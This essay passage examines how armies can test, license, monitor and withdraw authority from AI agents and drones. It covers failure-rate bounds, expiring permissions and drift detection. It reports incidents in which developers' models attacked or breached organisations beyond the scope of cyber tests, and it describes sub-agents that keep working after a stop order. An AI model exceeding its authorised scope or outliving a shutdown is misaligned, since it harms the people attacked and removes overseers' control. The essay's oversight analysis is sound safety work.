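Three of the ten claims testers can make concern what the agent may do. The first is that the agent is fit for a stated job under stated conditions, called its mission envelope. The second is that testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps that led to it, even when the result looks acceptable. For example, a supply plan may deliver enough fuel on paper, but the agent may have taken its figure for fuel stocks from a year-old database. A tester who read only the finished plan would pass it. The third is that a blocking program enforces the rules for the most dangerous actions.

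Three more claims concern change over time. The first is that testers can learn how much the agent's plans vary by chance by running the same problem repeatedly from the same starting memory. If identical trials put a convoy's arrival anywhere within a 40-minute span, an arrival time 20 minutes later in next month's plan is no sign of a change, but one three hours later is. The second claim is that engineers can trace such a change to its cause, and the third is that they can correct a false item everywhere it has spread before somebody acts on it.

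The remaining four concern groups of agents: that the group behaves as tests of its members predict, that testers can observe what the agents tell one another, that engineers can trace a mistake to its origin, and that they can detect behaviour that appears only in the group. These have less support. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Many of the methods they recommend exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in a headquarters.

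None of the ten claims covers supervisability, so an army could establish all of them and still not know whether its officers would catch the agent's mistakes. Testing supervisability would require experiments with people and a measured baseline of the agent's reliability, without which nobody can judge whether an officer relies on the agent too much.

In July 2026 two AI developers disclosed failures in their own testing. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents suggest that a general-purpose model pursuing a goal can exceed the scope its developers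 intended, even though the developers know the model better than any army would. The incidents do not show how often a drone would fail if its software can only steer, search and recognise vehicles, because that drone has far fewer ways to exceed its orders. A headquarters agent built on a general-purpose model is more similar to the systems in these incidents, but its tasks, tools and safeguards also differ from theirs.

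### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose engineers fly a drone's software 300 times in simulation and it never leaves its permitted area. The true rate of breaches may still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

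(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent a run.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of runs, gives almost the same answer.

If the army had 40 of these drones and each flew twice a day, there would be 80 flights a day. A breach rate of 1 per cent a flight would then produce an average of 0.8 breaches a day, with at least one breach on more than half of all days. The real rate may be much lower, but the 300 runs cannot rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

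| Clean runs | Upper bound per flight | Breaches the bound allows at 80 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 21 a day |
| 100 | 3% | 2.4 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 0.8 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 12 or 13 days |
| 7,200 | 0.04% | One a month |

The calculation overstates what many real tests show because their runs are not independent. If the engineers repeated ten scenarios 30 times each and the software did the same thing every time, they learned about only ten situations, so the first row of the table applies. The calculation also counts a run as clean if the test failed to detect a breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors who read "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Similarly, a simulator that records a drone's position once a minute may miss a 20-second crossing of the boundary.

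Results from supervised use have another flaw. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, a 2026 paper on when to let software agents act without approval, points out that a clean record under review partly reflects the reviewer's judgment. Suppose the lieutenant has refused every bad attack that her drones proposed. The drones' record of attacks is then spotless, and her commander may take it as a reason to stop requiring her approval, even though her refusals kept it clean.

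Even a sound bound applies only to the software and conditions that the engineers tested. After an update, the brigade has no runs of the new version, so the formula cannot rule out any failure rate. The engineers may argue that the update changed only the colours on the pilot's screen and that the old results still count. They may well be right, but the claim then rests on their argument as well as the 300 runs. Conditions can also change while the software stays the same, as when snow covers the fields or the enemy parks farm machinery under nets. The test rate is an average over conditions that the engineers chose, but the enemy will look for the condition in which the drone does worst. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that such certificates hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

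A court or parliamentary committee that hears "no breaches in testing" should ask how many runs there were, what counted as a breach, who chose the cases, and whether the army now uses the version that was tested. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported failure rate of 0 per cent may not mean zero failures if the developer does not state the number of trials and how it rounded the figure.

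Reviewers should also ask who ran the tests. For American autonomous systems, National Law Review expects the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems to handle development testing, and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Both would know the equipment well, but they also have the job of getting it into use quickly, so an outside reviewer would want to see the raw results.

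### Permission that expires

Some evidence about an agent can come only from using it, so Richard and colleagues treat permission to field it as an ongoing decision, with a named owner and conditions under which the permission expires.

For the drones, the permission might cover version 4.2 of the software, in this valley, until 30 November. It would end earlier if the software changed, the platoon moved or a drone attacked the wrong target. This permission governs whether the brigade may use the software at all, and is separate from the noon expiry in the brigade's authority table. The permission's owner, perhaps the operations officer, would have to state at each renewal what had changed and why the old results still applied. If the owner moved to another post, the successor would have to sign the permission or let it lapse.

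Not every change to an AI system needs a full new test. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from American rules for medical devices, which let a manufacturer agree a limited range of changes with the regulator in advance. An army could approve updates to map data beforehand but still require a retest for a new AI model.

The case against more reviews is that delay also kills people, because a base still waiting for permission to use its new jammer cannot use it when drones arrive. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An earlier Department of War release allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and requires an owner and a timeline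 for every barrier to approval (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*).

Time-limited approval is close to what Richard and colleagues propose, and it lets a force use equipment before all the evidence is in. But the release makes people responsible for the obstacles, whereas Richard and colleagues also want someone responsible for the doubts that remain once the obstacles are gone. Without that second responsibility, nobody in an army would be answerable for an outdated permission, even though officials would be answerable for delay.

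The release also exempts a system from a repeat safety review if its configuration and use stay the same, unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible for a gun turret running fixed software, but an agent with a growing memory can change without anyone noticing that it may need another review.

### Watching for change

To keep a permission current, the brigade needs to know what its software misses as well as what it reports. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a 2025 paper, describes an intelligence agency whose AI searches messages for bomb threats. The agency's human controllers sample both flagged and unflagged messages and compare the AI's warnings with threats they learn about from other sources.

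The drone platoon could do the same, though a small sample proves little. Suppose the drones take 2,000 photographs a day and flag 20. An analyst checks those 20 and a random 100 of the other 1,980, and finds no missed launchers. By the rule of three, the upper bound on missed launchers is still about 3 per cent of the unflagged photographs, or nearly 60 of them. Sampling every day lowers this bound if conditions stay the same. The analyst may learn more from one infantry report of a launcher that the drones flew over than from a week of sampling.

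Slow changes are easy to miss. Suppose a planning agent gives fuel convoys priority in 10 per cent of cases in June, and the share rises by one percentage point a week. After 20 weeks it reaches 30 per cent, but a monitor that sounds an alarm only when the share jumps five points in a week will stay silent. Richard and colleagues recommend also comparing the agent with a fixed reference. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests, and give it a sample of the same live problems. If the two disagree, somebody has to find out why, because the working agent may have learned something true since the copy was made.

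The brigade should also record how often officers reject the software's proposals and why, as Richard and colleagues recommend. An approval rate of 99 per cent could mean that the software is excellent or that officers are approving its proposals without reading them.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes combining such measures into a single Control Quality Score for military AI agents, with stronger responses as the score falls. Gradual responses are useful because a commander who can only leave a system alone or switch it off will tend to leave it alone for too long. But a combined score can mislead, because good radio links and well-rested operators may raise it even as the software starts to mistake tractors for launchers. Somebody also has to choose the score at which the brigade acts. Richard and colleagues regard setting that threshold, for any measure of changed behaviour,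 as one of the main unsolved problems.

### Taking authority back

A commander who sees a warning sign can narrow the system's limits, restore human approval for some decisions, or recall the system. He will often have to choose before he knows the cause. The Pentagon's 2012 list of causes of failure, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, includes malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks, which can all look the same from a command post. He should restrict the system first and investigate afterwards if waiting to find the cause could get people killed. But restricting some systems, such as a turret that shoots down incoming drones, could also get people killed, so he needs a replacement ready before he switches one off.

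When a commander withdraws a lieutenant's authority, the other lieutenants see it and may become timid. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that software does not respond to career incentives. A commander can therefore restrict a drone on slight suspicion and restore its permission the next day without this risk. With a lieutenant, he should first ask why she acted as she did, then withdraw only her authority over the kind of decision she got wrong, and tell her how she can regain it. If she knowingly exceeded her authority, he should withdraw more.

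Stopping an agent does not always stop the work it has delegated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for organisations that use AI agents, describes sub-agents that keep running after someone shuts down the supervising agent that launched them. It proposes passing the stop signal down the chain, giving each agent less authority than the one above it, and having each agent check before every important action that its permission is still valid.

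Manufacturers may find a fault before the army does, but they cannot always act on it. According to Small Wars Journal, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Such contracts would prevent a company from switching off a weapon during a battle over a commercial or political dispute. A company that discovers a dangerous error would therefore need a quick way to reach an officer who can ground the drones.

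A drone that has lost every link cannot receive orders, so the brigade has to arrange most of the withdrawal of its authority before launch, by setting an expiry time and conditions that the drone can check itself. If the drones took off at 10:00 with permission to attack for two hours, the commander knows that they may attack until noon. Until then he can still keep friendly troops out of their area, stop further launches, and send another aircraft to relay the recall from closer range. He can also warn his air defences that they may have to shoot the drones down. An enemy may try to forge a recall, so the drones need a way to check that any recall is genuine.

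A lieutenant out of contact is easier to reach than an AI system, since a messenger or a neighbouring unit can bring her the order withdrawing her authority. Her commander can also tell her in advance which events end that authority, such as hearing of a ceasefire from any source she trusts.

The table applies these responses to signs that a brigade might see.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Response | If the link is down |
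|---|---|---|---|
| **Launcher reports double in a week** | More launchers, enemy decoys, snow or a software update | Restore approval for every attack and check against another source | Let attack permissions expire and launch only unarmed drones |
| **A drone leaves its area** | Jammed navigation, a wrong map or a fault | Recall it and inspect others with the same map and software | The onboard control program turns it back or lands it. Warn troops and air defences along its path |
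| **Several drones make the same mistake** | Shared software fault or enemy deception | Recall every drone with that version | Stop launches and keep troops clear until the last permission ends |
| **An agent uses a source nobody approved** | New connection, update or intrusion | Cut the connection and retest | Staff on the spot disconnect it by hand |
| **An agent changes priorities without a new report** | Misread intent or out-of-date memory | Return to the last approved priorities and require approval for changes | Lower headquarters follow the last order a person signed |
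| **Sub-agents keep working after a stop order** | The order did not pass down the chain | Revoke each sub-agent's permission separately | Each permission expires on its own |
| **An officer approves almost everything** | Reliable software, overload or habit | Send her fewer requests and have someone recheck a sample | Unanswered requests expire without action |
| **A lieutenant attacks outside her limits** | Unclear orders, a changed situation or misuse | Ask for her reasons, then take back that decision, or more if she misused it | Send a messenger. Her authority ends at its expiry time in any case |
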